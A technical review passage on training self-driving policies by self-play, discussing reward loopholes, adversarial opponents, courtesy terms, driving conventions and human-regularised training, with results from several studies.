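| Failure | Main cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a red light in the oncoming lane | Mis-stated goal | Penalise driving through the junction on red, whichever lane the car used |
| Light changes after the car crosses the line | Simulator differs from the test | Use one definition of a violation in both |
| Not stopping at an empty stop sign | Goal leaves out the rule | Mark stop signs separately and penalise not stopping |
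| Taking another driver's priority | Goal leaves out the rule | Add examples of human driving |
| Passing a waiting pedestrian | Goal leaves out the rule | Penalise it |
| Relying on others to make room | Training traffic differs from the test | Add traffic that doesn't cooperate |
| Stopping in tight turns | Probably different maps | Train on such turns |
| Clipping the road edge | Possibly too little training | Train longer and use a larger network |

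Sisask and colleagues propose the junction and pedestrian penalties, human data, longer training and larger networks. The other repairs follow from the causes. Priority is hard to put into a reward because the team has not yet found a general way for software to decide whether a car yielded.

The case for larger networks is weak so far, since size made little difference in preliminary experiments. The Transformer also had fewer collisions in Waymax than Deep Sets despite a tenth of the driving experience, so the design of the network may matter as much as the amount of training. More training would also leave the gap beside the stop line open and give the car more chances to find it while exploring.

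*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a harsher response to violations. The simulator immediately stops a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light, so the car can't collect the reward that made the violation worthwhile. The stopped car also becomes an obstacle for the others. Some other cars follow recorded paths and never react, so the learner loses reward if it relies on them to make room. But the simulator can only stop a car if it detects the violation, and a car that drives around the end of a stop line would keep going.

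### Going back and trying another style

Adding rules to the reward doesn't help much when a car already has the right goal but keeps failing in the same way. For example, a car that waits too long for a gap runs out of time, and more self-play often produces the same hesitation. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a moment before the failure and tries again with a different driving style. It does this after ordinary self-play, with a policy that, like Gigaflow's, can drive in several styles.

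The critic helps choose where to restart. Let H be the critic's highest estimate in a period of up to six seconds before the failure, and F its estimate at the failure itself. CounterPlay picks the latest saved moment at which the estimate was at least

H − 0.5(H − F)

If H is 0.8 and F is 0.2, the threshold is 0.5. If the estimates are 0.7 three seconds before the failure, 0.55 at two seconds and 0.3 at one second (all invented), the car restarts from two seconds before. By one second before, it may be too late to change the outcome.

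From there, the simulator runs the scene once in the original style and once in each of five others, from cautious to aggressive. The other drivers keep their own styles and react to what the car does. A retry succeeds only if the car reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road, and does better than the original attempt. It also must not cause another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than in the original attempt. The simulator then reruns the successful style with new random choices, and it must pass again.

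After a successful retry, training adjusts the policy's action probabilities in its normal style, at each step, towards those of the style that worked. The car learns to go sooner in that situation without becoming more aggressive everywhere. About 41% of searches found a suitable retry and 88% of those passed the repeat, so roughly 36% of searches produced a retry that could be used for training.

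Wei and colleagues started with a policy trained for 100 billion steps, then trained it for another billion steps with each method. They tested on 1,000 situations with many interactions, each in eight kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and lane position.

| Policy | Style in the test | Score out of 100 | At-fault collisions |
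|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| More self-play | Normal | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| CounterPlay | Normal | 66.6 | 2.57% |
| Original | Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| CounterPlay | Aggressive | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Most of the gain comes from runs in which the car had previously run out of time. CounterPlay completed 46% of those runs, compared with 5% for additional self-play training. That is about 850 extra successes in 8,000 runs, but CounterPlay also failed about 270 runs that the original policy had completed. Switching the original policy to its aggressive style raised the score more than CounterPlay did in the normal style, but it also led to more at-fault collisions.

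The retries need to use a different driving style. When they kept the original style, the score reached only 59.8. A reward that works well for training can also be a poor way to judge a finished drive. When the researchers chose as the teacher the retry with the highest reward under its own style, instead of judging all retries by the same outcomes, the score fell to 63.4.

CounterPlay could help with the standoffs in the Tartu study, where both vehicles brake and neither moves again. It wouldn't fix the red-light loophole and might even reinforce it, because the check on each retry covers arrival, collisions and leaving the road but not traffic law. A retry in which the car drove past a red light in the oncoming lane and arrived safely could become an example for the car to learn from.

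## Where does aggressive driving come from, and why is it trained on purpose?

The hesitant cars in CounterPlay improved by copying retries in another style, often a bolder one. Some boldness is useful. An assertive driver takes their turn or a gap within the rules, for example by pulling out promptly when there is enough room, while an aggressive driver breaks the rules or puts others at risk. A car can learn to drive aggressively because doing so increases its reward. Engineers also train aggressive drivers deliberately, mostly as opponents for the car they want to improve. A planner that predicts human reactions can also become aggressive, because it can work out that people usually brake for a car that cuts in.

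### When pushing in pays

Take the two cars at the parked vans again, where passing first is worth 2 points, passing second 1, and waiting together 0. Let K be the penalty for a collision, which was 10 in the original example. If the other car goes with probability p, going is better than yielding when

2(1 − p) − Kp > p, which means p < 2/(3 + K)

With K at 10, a car does better to go only if the other car has less than a 15% chance of going. With K at 1, that threshold rises to 50%. When a car with a low penalty meets one with a high penalty, the first is more willing to go and the second more willing to yield. Both get through, so training rewards the first for pushing in and the second for giving way. Two cars with a low penalty collide more often. If both have K at 1 and choose at random, each goes half the time and they collide in a quarter of their meetings, compared with one in 42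 when both have K at 10.

A high collision penalty doesn't prevent pushiness if the reward counts only the car's own progress. Suppose a car forces its way into a queue, saving itself 5 seconds and delaying each of the ten drivers behind it by 1 second. The drivers lose 10 seconds in total, twice what the car saves, but the car's reward still goes up. Each Gigaflow car maximises its own return, so delaying others doesn't lower that return unless it leads to contact or delays the car too.

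### A different driver in every car

If every simulated driver has the same reward weights, the learner rarely encounters drivers that respond to a red light differently than it does. Reward conditioning solves this by giving each driver its own weights as an input to the shared policy.

At the start of an episode, the simulator draws each driver's weights at random. One driver might get a collision penalty of 2.8 and a red-light penalty of 0.9, while another gets 0.2 and 0.05. The simulator scores each driver by its own weights and gives them to the policy as inputs. Running a red light therefore lowers the return a lot when the red-light penalty is high and hardly at all when it is close to zero. The policy learns to stop in the first case and to go in the second if the way is clear.

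Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy this way in Gigaflow, and it covers a continuous range of driving styles. Some drivers are nearly indifferent to harsh braking, and a rare few will drive against traffic. An engineer can select a style by changing the network's inputs, without retraining it.

No driver can see another driver's weights, so a car approaching a green light can't tell whether a car approaching the red light on the crossing road will stop. If every car always stopped at red lights, slowing down to check would only waste time. But a short delay reduces a Gigaflow car's reward so little that checking is worthwhile even if only a few drivers run red lights.

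Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver that could stay safe without other people's cooperation. That is also why they added the faulty cars that brake at random or fail to see others. A car that brakes at random gives no warning, whereas an aggressive driver is pursuing a goal, so its speed and position give some warning of what it will do.

Random weights produce many kinds of aggression, but they don't target the learner's weak points. A policy that mishandles one unusual kind of cut-in may encounter it only a few times in millions of episodes. Adversarial training targets such weaknesses by rewarding another driver for causing failures.

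### An opponent with a reward for crashing

Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Policies*, tried this with a method called MAD-ARL at a single T-junction in the CARLA simulator. Two cars first learned to cross the junction from camera images, using PPO. They lost 100 points for a collision and 0.5 for driving off the road or out of the lane. The researchers then froze both policies and trained a third car, the adversary, to disrupt them. Finally, the first two cars resumed learning with the trained adversary still at the junction.

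They built two adversaries. One gained 5 points for every collision. The other gained nothing for collisions but 0.05 points for driving off the road or out of its lane, so it crossed the junction erratically without trying to hit anyone. The table gives the rate of collisions with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 | 0 |
| Collision-seeking adversary, before retraining | 0.19 | 0.10 |
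| Collision-seeking adversary, after retraining | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Off-road adversary, before retraining | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Off-road adversary, after retraining | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Both adversaries exposed failures that never occurred without them. But retraining against the collision-seeking car quadrupled the second car's collision rate. Sharif and Marijan argue that the off-road adversary kept its distance, so the other cars could learn to avoid it, while the collision-seeking one kept crashing into them. The evidence is limited to one junction and five test episodes for each comparison. Retraining was also less than half as long as the original training, so more practice might have helped.

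### Danger that a driver can survive

A driving policy learns little from an adversary that always causes a crash. If a vehicle swerves into the path of a car doing 15 m/s, 0.3 seconds before contact, braking at 8 m/s² shortens the distance the car covers in that time by only 36 centimetres, so it crashes whatever it does. Every action has about the same return, so training doesn't favour any of them. But the critic learns to give a low value to the situations that came before, which can push the policy towards avoiding other vehicles altogether. If the same car gets two seconds' warning of an obstacle 30 metres ahead, it can stop in 14 metres, so braking has a much higher return than not braking.

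Zhang, Biswas and colleagues, in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024), built this requirement into the adversary's reward. The researchers, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, train two policies called the teacher and the student. The teacher controls some of the vehicles in a scene and tries to make the student crash. It then has to drive the student's vehicles through the same scene itself. Leaving out some details, its reward is

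student's crashes − teacher's crashes + β × realism

where realism measures how closely the driving matches recorded human driving, and β sets how much that counts. With one student vehicle, the first two terms give these values:

| | Teacher crashes | Teacher gets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Student crashes** | 0 | +1 |
| **Student gets through** | −1 | 0 |

The teacher is rewarded only for scenes that it can handle and the student can't, so it gains nothing from an unavoidable crash or a scene the student can already handle. As the student improves, the teacher has to find harder scenes. If neither can improve further, the student must handle every solvable scene that is realistic enough, because otherwise it could do better by copying the teacher. The researchers prove this for policies that can represent any behaviour, which real networks can't.

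The teacher can also gain an unfair advantage by attacking the student's car harder than its own, because it controls every vehicle in its own attempt. The researchers prevent this by replaying the attacking vehicles' movements, so that both policies face the same attack.

They tested the resulting student on recorded highway traffic and on more than 100 hand-designed emergencies, such as cut-ins and sudden braking. The table compares it with the same network trained in four other ways.

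| Training method | Collisions in emergencies | Collisions in normal highway traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.4% | 1.88% |
| Imitation with a collision penalty | 26.7% | 0.37% |
| Ordinary self-play | 13.7% | 0.99% |
| Adversary with a fixed goal | 12.7% | 1.42% |
| Teacher and student | 8.2% | 0.00% |

The fixed-goal adversary greatly improved emergency driving compared with plain imitation, but it improved driving in normal traffic much less. The teacher-student method improved both.

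Removing the teacher's penalty for its own crashes reduced the student's collision rate in emergencies to 2.1%, compared with 8.8% for the full method in this experiment, but raised its collision rate in normal traffic from zero to 1.75%. The student had become so cautious that it made extreme evasive manoeuvres when nothing was wrong. Removing the realism term made the scenes so strange that practising on them didn't prepare the student for the emergencies, and it crashed in 18.6% of those emergencies.

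The trained teacher can also generate challenging scenes for other driving software. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues used it to train two systems that drive from simulated lidar. One of them, which detects separate objects, crashed in 58% of the emergencies after training on ordinary highway recordings. It crashed in 6% when trained with scenes from the fixed-goal adversary, and in none when trained with the teacher's scenes.

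The other system estimates which parts of the road are occupied, without identifying objects. Its collision rate also fell from 52% to zero, but it then covered 35% less distance on normal highways. So even an adversary limited to survivable situations can make a car drive timidly. The emergencies also came from the company itself, and all of these results come from simulation.

### Counting on people to brake

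An adversary stays behind in the simulator when training ends. A car that has learned to influence people takes the habit onto the road.

Older planning programs predict where each person will drive and then keep the car out of the way. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting driving as physically safe but defensive and hard for others to read. These predictions also leave out that what a person does next depends partly on what the car does. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) includes people's reactions to the car in the plan.

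Write x for the current situation, u for the car's planned actions and h for the human's. The car chooses the u that maximises

R(x, u, h*(u)), where h*(u) is the h that maximises H(x, u, h)

R is the car's reward, and H is an estimate of the human's. For a given plan, the car computes the human's best response and scores the two together. H comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain examples of driving. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter published by the National Academies, describes collecting the examples in a driving simulator. When estimating H, the model allows for people who don't always choose their best action. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so better actions are more likely but not certain.

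Suppose the car gets 3 points for merging ahead of a human driver and 1 for merging behind. The driver loses 1 point by braking and 10 in a collision. A planner that assumes the driver will keep a constant speed predicts that merging ahead will cause a crash, so it merges behind. A planner that accounts for the driver's reaction predicts that the driver will brake to avoid the larger penalty, so it merges ahead.

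Nobody programmed the car to cut in. Sadigh and colleagues report that it also blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. The car's influence can therefore be polite or pushy, depending on what it is rewarded for. They conclude from a user study that the car can change people's behavior as intended. This supports the idea that people react roughly as the model predicts, but it doesn't establish how often they react differently.

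Those failures matter because the planner's model leaves them out. In the merging example, the model predicts that the person will brake, so the predicted number of collisions is zero. Raising the car's collision penalty from 10 to 10,000 changes nothing, since the planner multiplies it by zero. If one driver in 100 is looking at a phone, the car will still cut in on that driver, who may not brake.

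One remedy is to find out whether the driver is paying attention. In related work, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh and colleagues reward the car for reducing its uncertainty:

r = E(before) − E(after) + λ × progress towards the goal

E is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the car is about the driver, and λ sets the weight on progress. The car can learn more by nudging towards the driver's lane and watching the response than by following.

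For example, say the car considers a driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, an uncertainty of 1 bit. Attentive drivers brake after a nudge 90% of the time and distracted ones 20% (invented figures). If the driver brakes, the probability that they are attentive rises to 82%. If they don't, it drops to 11%. The average uncertainty afterwards is 0.6 bits, so the nudge reduces uncertainty by 0.4 bits. The car may then cut in only on attentive drivers. But the nudge startles people, and it is riskiest with the distracted drivers it is meant to detect.

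### Putting a price on inconvenience

Sun and colleagues respond to this kind of planning in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018). They observe that as planners take more account of how people react, the cars are becoming more aggressive. Their remedy is to charge the car for the inconvenience it causes:

total cost = car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

The inconvenience is the lowest cost the person can achieve given the car's plan, minus the lowest cost they could have achieved if the car had done something that suited them better. The weight λ sets how much courtesy counts.

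Suppose merging ahead delays only the person, by 4 seconds, and merging behind delays only the car, by 3 seconds. If the car weights the person's lost time by λ, merging ahead counts as a loss of 4λ and merging behind as a loss of 3, so the car gives way once λ is above 0.75. In the experiments, a courteous car left people more room when it merged. Sun and colleagues also found that adding courtesy to a model of human drivers helps explain recorded highway driving. People apparently already give up some convenience for others, so a car without a courtesy term may be more selfish than the drivers around it.

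Psychologists have a similar measure called social value orientation. It expresses how much someone cares about others as an angle φ:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other person's reward

At 0° a person cares only about their own reward, at 45° about both equally, and at 90° only about the other's. A negative angle describes someone who gains from the other's loss. In the merging example, going ahead saves the car 3 seconds and delays the person by 4, so the car goes ahead only if 3 cos φ is greater than 4 sin φ. That is true when φ is below about 37°, the angle at which tan φ is 0.75. The turning point is the same as before because tan φ takes the place of λ in this example.

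The angle can describe other drivers as well as the car. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting and colleagues estimated each driver's angle from how they moved and used it to predict what they would do next. This reduced the error in predicted human trajectories by 25%. A car with this estimate can wait for a selfish driver and go ahead of a generous one. That makes sense for traffic flow, but considerate drivers get cut off more often. If the car mistakes a selfish driver for a generous one, it may also pull out in front of someone who doesn't intend to slow down.

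### Narrow streets and stubborn drivers

Neither complete selfishness nor complete politeness works well when two cars meet on a street narrowed by parked cars. Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021), in *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, trained simulated cars for exactly this situation. At each decision, about four times a second, a car can keep going, pull over into a gap on its right or stop in the shared lane. When the cars are less than 80 metres apart, each earns

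((1 − c) × own speed + c × other car's speed) / 10

per step, with speeds in metres per second. The cooperativeness c lies between 0, for a driver interested only in its own progress, and 0.5, for one that doesn't mind which car moves. As an angle of social value orientation, that is a range from 0° to 45°.

The simulator draws c at random for each car. As in Gigaflow, the driving policy receives only its own car's value, so it has to infer from the other car's movements whether that car is about to yield. During training, the critic also receives the other car's value, which helps it estimate how well an action worked.

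Killing and colleagues tested every pair of six cooperativeness settings, with 1,000 street layouts per pair. In their best-performing policy, a car with c at 0.3 got through 99.5% of the time, whatever the other car's setting. That car still gives its own speed more than twice the weight of the other car's. Averaged over several training runs, the success rate at the best setting was 99.1%, against 89.1% and 96.4% for two sets of hand-written rules. The hand-written rules failed mainly when both cars had the same options, just as two identical policies can get stuck at the parked vans. Cars using the learned policy could usually decide who went first from small differences in movement.

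The cars did worst in extreme pairs, with success about 5.5 percentage points lower in the least favourable pairings than in the best setting. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Killing says the main remaining problems are two overly aggressive cars meeting and two overly passive ones meeting. Two aggressive cars both try to maximise their own progress, while two passive cars hesitate because neither has a preference about which goes first. He adds that human passengers might be quite unhappy with some of the manoeuvres.

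The reward may contribute to the trouble between aggressive cars. Killing and colleagues wanted fast crashes to be worse than a standoff, so a car that collides loses 3 points or its speed in metres per second, whichever is greater, while a car that runs out of time loses 3. A stuck car therefore loses no more by bumping the other at walking pace than by waiting until time runs out.

When Killing and colleagues paired policies from separate training runs, the average success rate stayed at 99.1% and the drop in the worst pairings shrank to about 3 points. They suggest that two copies of one policy share a weakness, while a different policy can compensate for it. They did not test the cars with human drivers or outside simulation.

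### When the aggression reaches the finished car

Training against aggressive drivers works best when the finished car was rewarded for something different from its opponents. The teacher is rewarded for causing crashes, while the student, the only one that goes on to drive, is rewarded for avoiding them. The attacks must also be avoidable and realistic. The collision-seeking car in MAD-ARL probably gave the others too little chance to avoid it, and Waabi's student drove worse in normal traffic when the researchers dropped either condition. Even attacks that meet both conditions can make a car overly cautious, as happened with one of the two lidar systems.

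Reward conditioning separates the two styles less, because the same network drives both the cautious and the aggressive cars. The network can still drive aggressively after training, so a car stays cautious only if the engineers choose suitable inputs and the network responds to them reliably. The Tartu results suggest that the inputs strongly affect driving, since cars with the lowest collision penalties were involved in about half of all collisions. In CounterPlay's tests, however, the original policy caused almost as many collisions in its normal style as in its aggressive one, so most of the risk didn't come from the aggressive setting.

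Varying the drivers a car meets also doesn't guarantee that it will stop relying on others to give way. Sisask and colleagues varied the collision penalty from driver to driver and still found that their policy relied too much on cooperation, perhaps because many of the copies of itself it met were cautious enough to brake for it.

With planners that influence people, cutting in is part of how the finished car drives, so there is no separate aggressive behavior to leak into it. The weight on courtesy sets how pushy the car is, much like the assertive mode a driver can choose in a commercial car.

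Engineers can look for unwanted aggression by testing the policy at the exact settings they plan to use, among drivers who refuse to yield. They also need to test it in ordinary traffic and measure progress as well as collisions. The Waabi system that drove 35% less far on normal highways would have had a perfect score if only collisions were counted.

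## Do rules learned among copies of one driver work among people?

A policy trained by self-play may follow a rule at the parked vans that always works among its copies but fails with people who follow the opposite rule, and the mismatch doesn't show up during training.

### Left-driving and right-driving groups

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) demonstrated the problem on a simple traffic grid. Ten simulated agents each travel to a goal and can detect only the agents near them. An agent gets 1 point for reaching its goal, then receives a new one. It loses 0.1 points for hitting a wall and 5 for hitting another agent.

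The researchers repeated the training 20 times. The agents learned to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and both conventions earned high rewards. The researchers then placed an agent from one run among nine agents from another. The agent did well if the others drove on the same side, and worse if they didn't. Longer self-play wouldn't solve this, because neither side is better than the other.

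Their remedy is to give the learner a few examples of what the existing group does. Training then maximises

return + λ × Σ ln π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the observed action a in situation o. The sum covers all the examples, and λ sets how much they count. With 20 examples, two from each agent, the newcomer learned to drive on the group's side and earned nearly as much as an agent that had trained with the group. A network that only imitated the same 20 examples drove badly.

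Such a small number of examples is enough because they only need to show which convention the group follows. If, for illustration, each observed move is twice as likely under the correct convention as under the other, ten independent moves favour the correct one by about 1,000 to 1. These moves contain very little information about how to drive, but the car learns that through self-play.

Examples can also lead agents to a convention that self-play would miss. In another of their games, two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that hunts alone earns nothing, so agents that trained together never settled on hunting, while those that also had examples from hunters often did. Leaving a gap for a merging car poses the same problem on the road.

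The groups in these experiments were also trained agents, and each group followed one stable convention. Human drivers are less consistent, so twenty observations of a real junction might include several people breaking the local rule.

### Making way for an ambulance

Countries also differ in which way drivers should move for an emergency vehicle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, includes a small experiment on this. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5, one on the US rule of yielding to the right and the other on the Indian rule of yielding to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people checked them. In each test, a version of GPT-4 that can process images described a traffic scene, and each fine-tuned model chose an action.

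The specialised models failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), typically because they didn't clear a path for the emergency vehicle. Two ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%), a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The experiment is weaker evidence about self-driving cars because the models chose actions from text descriptions, and neither had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The researchers also gave the models conflicting rules on purpose, so the result shows how much harm a conflict can do, but not how often self-play would produce one. A company that moved its cars from the US to India would presumably retrain them. Unwritten habits, such as how small a gap a driver will accept, are harder to handle because an engineer may not know they need changing.

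### A small pull towards human driving

Human-regularised self-play adds a penalty for straying from a model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data the method needs. Their reward for arriving safely doesn't cover lanes, speed or giving way.

Training has two stages. In the first, a network called the anchor learns to imitate recorded drivers. The recordings come from a Waymo dataset of nine-second traffic scenes, and the researchers used only the path of Waymo's own vehicle, which an expert was driving by hand. Two hundred scenes give 30 minutes of driving. The researchers then freeze the anchor and train a new policy from scratch by self-play, minimising

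L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[D(τ ‖ π)]

D(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) × ln(τ(a | o) / π(a | o))

- θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network.
- L_PPO is the usual PPO objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better. It also includes the critic's prediction error and a small bonus for exploring.
- τ is the anchor and π the policy. Each assigns a probability to every action a in situation o.
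- D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.
- E is the average over the situations that the policy itself gets into during training.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty, here 0.075.

Suppose the anchor waits at a narrow gap with probability 80% and goes with probability 20%. If the policy gives each action 50%, D is 0.19. If the policy goes 95% of the time, D is 1.91. Multiplying by λ gives penalties of 0.014 and 0.14, which are small compared with the −1 for a collision, so the policy can still depart from the anchor when that clearly improves its return. But when two conventions earn the same return, even a small penalty is enough to decide between them.

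The penalty applies in every situation the policy encounters, whereas the examples in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method apply only in the situations they record. The penalty works even though the anchor drives poorly. With 30 minutes of data, the anchor reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic, while the policy trained with it succeeded in about 97%.

### What 30 minutes of recordings changed

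Cornelisse and colleagues trained each policy for 20 billion steps, equal to about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. They tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user repeats its recorded movements. For comparison, they also tested SMART, a network that learns by imitation, including a version trained on the full 52-day dataset.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
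|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The resulting rate was less than half that of the imitation network, which had 2,500 times as much data. The differences in collision rate between 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of data are within the margin of error. When each drove among copies of itself, the imitation network collided in 6.1% of scenes and the 30-minute policy in 0.2%. The imitation network probably did worse because it never practised with drivers that react.

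However, with 30 minutes of human data, the policy left the road more than twice as often as it did without any. The imperfect anchor may have been pulling it off the road. Collisions and road departures together affected 3.3% of trips without human data, 3.4% with 30 minutes and 2.8% with three hours.

The collisions also became less severe. The researchers estimated the sudden change in the car's velocity at impact, which is closely related to the risk of injury. For two cars of equal mass closing at 10 m/s, their formula gives 5.5 m/s. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions exceeded 15 mph (24 km/h), compared with 2.0% with it. That is roughly 50 severe collisions in 10,000 scenes against one. The worst fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s. (The published average for the policy without human data, 2.1 m/s, is too low to fit these shares, so it probably covers a different set of collisions.)

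Much of the difference comes from haste. The policy trained without human data finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the policy trained with it. Because later rewards are discounted, the reward alone encourages the car to rush, whereas people usually want to arrive on time rather than as early as possible. In the researchers' videos, the policy without human data drives through narrow gaps and swerves around other vehicles. The other policy follows at a greater distance, gives way at junctions and waits for others to pass. The videos are selected examples, but the measurements are consistent with them. Adding human data reduced the average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, and the sideways distance from 2.4 to 1.3 metres.

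### Harder scenes and traffic that reacts

In most of the recorded scenes, the car hardly interacts with anyone else on the road. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore picked the 200 scenes in which the most paths crossed and ran each one ten times. They also repeated the test with the Intelligent Driver Model controlling the other cars, so that those cars react. The table gives at-fault collisions.

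| Training | Human driving data | Replayed people | Rule-based cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 2.7% | Not reported |

The table doesn't support the researchers' claim that their method keeps the same margins over the others in these scenes. Against replayed people, 30 minutes of data now halves the at-fault rate instead of cutting it by two thirds, and the imitation network does about as well. Among cars that react, three hours of data makes almost no difference. Thirty hours still helps, although 200 scenes is a small sample.

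The policies also depend on more human data than those 30 minutes. Self-play takes its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, which total 125 hours of traffic. In the difficult scenes with replayed people, the 30-minute policy was at fault in 34.6% of runs after training on only ten layouts, compared with 2.6% after training on 50,000. Collecting this information is cheaper than collecting good demonstrations, but it still requires recording real traffic.

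### A larger model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger model of human driving. The model learned from the same Waymo dataset and predicts the next movement of every road user in a scene, choosing each from 200 short movements. It uses information from the whole scene, while the policy has only what one driver could observe. *SPACER* is meant to produce realistic traffic for testing other driving software.

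The anchor adds α ln τ(a | s) to the reward, where s is the whole scene, so a movement that people often make earns more than one they rarely make. Training also penalises the KL divergence D(π ‖ τ), which reverses the order used by Cornelisse and colleagues. Their penalty grows without limit if the policy stops doing something that people do, whereas SPACeR's grows without limit if the policy keeps doing something that people almost never do, such as reversing down a street.

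Waymo's realism test has a theoretical maximum score of 1. Ordinary self-play scored 0.710, an earlier form of human-regularised self-play scored 0.716, and SPACeR scored 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but SPACeR's policy is about 50 times smaller and simulates nearly ten times as many scenes per second.

Nearly all the improvement came from the KL penalty. The extra reward for likely movements didn't help on its own, perhaps because it favours the most common choice, whereas real drivers vary. With the penalty in place, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for arriving, which had given cars an incentive to rush. Realism rose slightly when they did.

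The size of the anchor mattered less. The smallest one scored only 0.64 for realism, but the policy trained with it scored 0.73. This fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a weak anchor can steer self-play. However, pedestrians and cyclists followed recordings throughout SPACeR's main training, so the policy may have learned some human habits directly from them.

Realism scores are also a poor measure of safety. Chang and colleagues describe a simulated car that was scored lower because it drove straight on, legally and without leaving the road, where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. Cornelisse and colleagues found that the full-data imitation network scored higher for realism than their own policy (0.755 against 0.725), even though it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

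### Can a detailed reward replace human data?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow's policy drives realistically without any human data in training. This need not contradict the case for an anchor, because Gigaflow gets information about human conventions in other ways. Its engineers gave each lane on the map a direction and made the reward penalise driving against traffic, so the policy can't settle on the wrong side of the road, as half of a set of training runs might on a plain grid.

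The 2.1% and 0.7% at-fault rates don't settle the disagreement either, because they show what human data adds to a very simple reward, not what it would add to Gigaflow's detailed reward and more varied traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues consider Gigaflow's approach laborious and fragile because engineers have to find the right reward terms by trial and error. But they also suggest using its "blind" drivers in their own training, so the two approaches could be combined.

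Gigaflow's at-fault rate in recorded situations was far below 0.6%, but the comparison is unfair because the other cars in that test could brake and Gigaflow's developers judged fault themselves. A fair comparison would test both policies in the same scenes with the same definition of fault.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* shows how much a policy's score depends on the traffic around it. It tested a self-play policy with a simple reward in 1,000 busy scenes, scoring each drive for safety, arrival and quality. The policy averaged 60 out of 100 among copies of itself, 47 among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model and 39 among replayed human drivers. A version of SMART, which had learned from recordings of human driving, did best among the replayed drivers, scoring 38, compared with 28 among the Intelligent Driver Model cars. Each policy did best in the kind of traffic it had learned from,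 but the self-play policy still scored slightly higher than SMART among the replayed drivers.

### People who can't react

A replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever the test car does. This makes the test demanding in one respect, because a car that has learned to rely on others to brake will hit a replayed driver even when a real person might have let it in.

The way researchers assign fault can hide the same habit. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as the car's fault only if the other vehicle is ahead of it at impact and the car is moving towards that vehicle. If the car cuts in 5 metres ahead of a replayed vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster, that vehicle hits it from behind one second later. Under this rule, the car isn't at fault, though most people would blame it.

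Counting every collision has the opposite problem. If the test car drives more slowly than the person in the recording did, the vehicle behind may run into it, because that vehicle repeats its recorded motion and can't brake in response. This probably explains why collisions that weren't the car's fault rose from 0.6% of scenes without human data to 1.3% with 30 minutes of it, since the policy with human data drives more slowly. On a real road, most drivers behind it would have slowed down.

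A policy can also learn to exploit the test. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some cars among replayed drivers instead of by self-play. These cars had the lowest at-fault collision rate in replayed traffic, 0.2% to 0.3%, but when driving among copies of themselves, they collided more often than cars trained by self-play did. They had learned to avoid vehicles that never react, which isn't enough when two cars have to work out who goes first.

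Researchers can use a replay to check whether the car waits at the parked vans when the other driver is already coming through, but not whether that driver would have stopped, hesitated or misread the car's slow approach as an offer to wait. Simulated rule-based cars can't answer this either, because the Intelligent Driver Model they follow doesn't include negotiation. The question has to be tested with human drivers, who could encounter each policy in a driving simulator or on a test track before anyone tries it in traffic.

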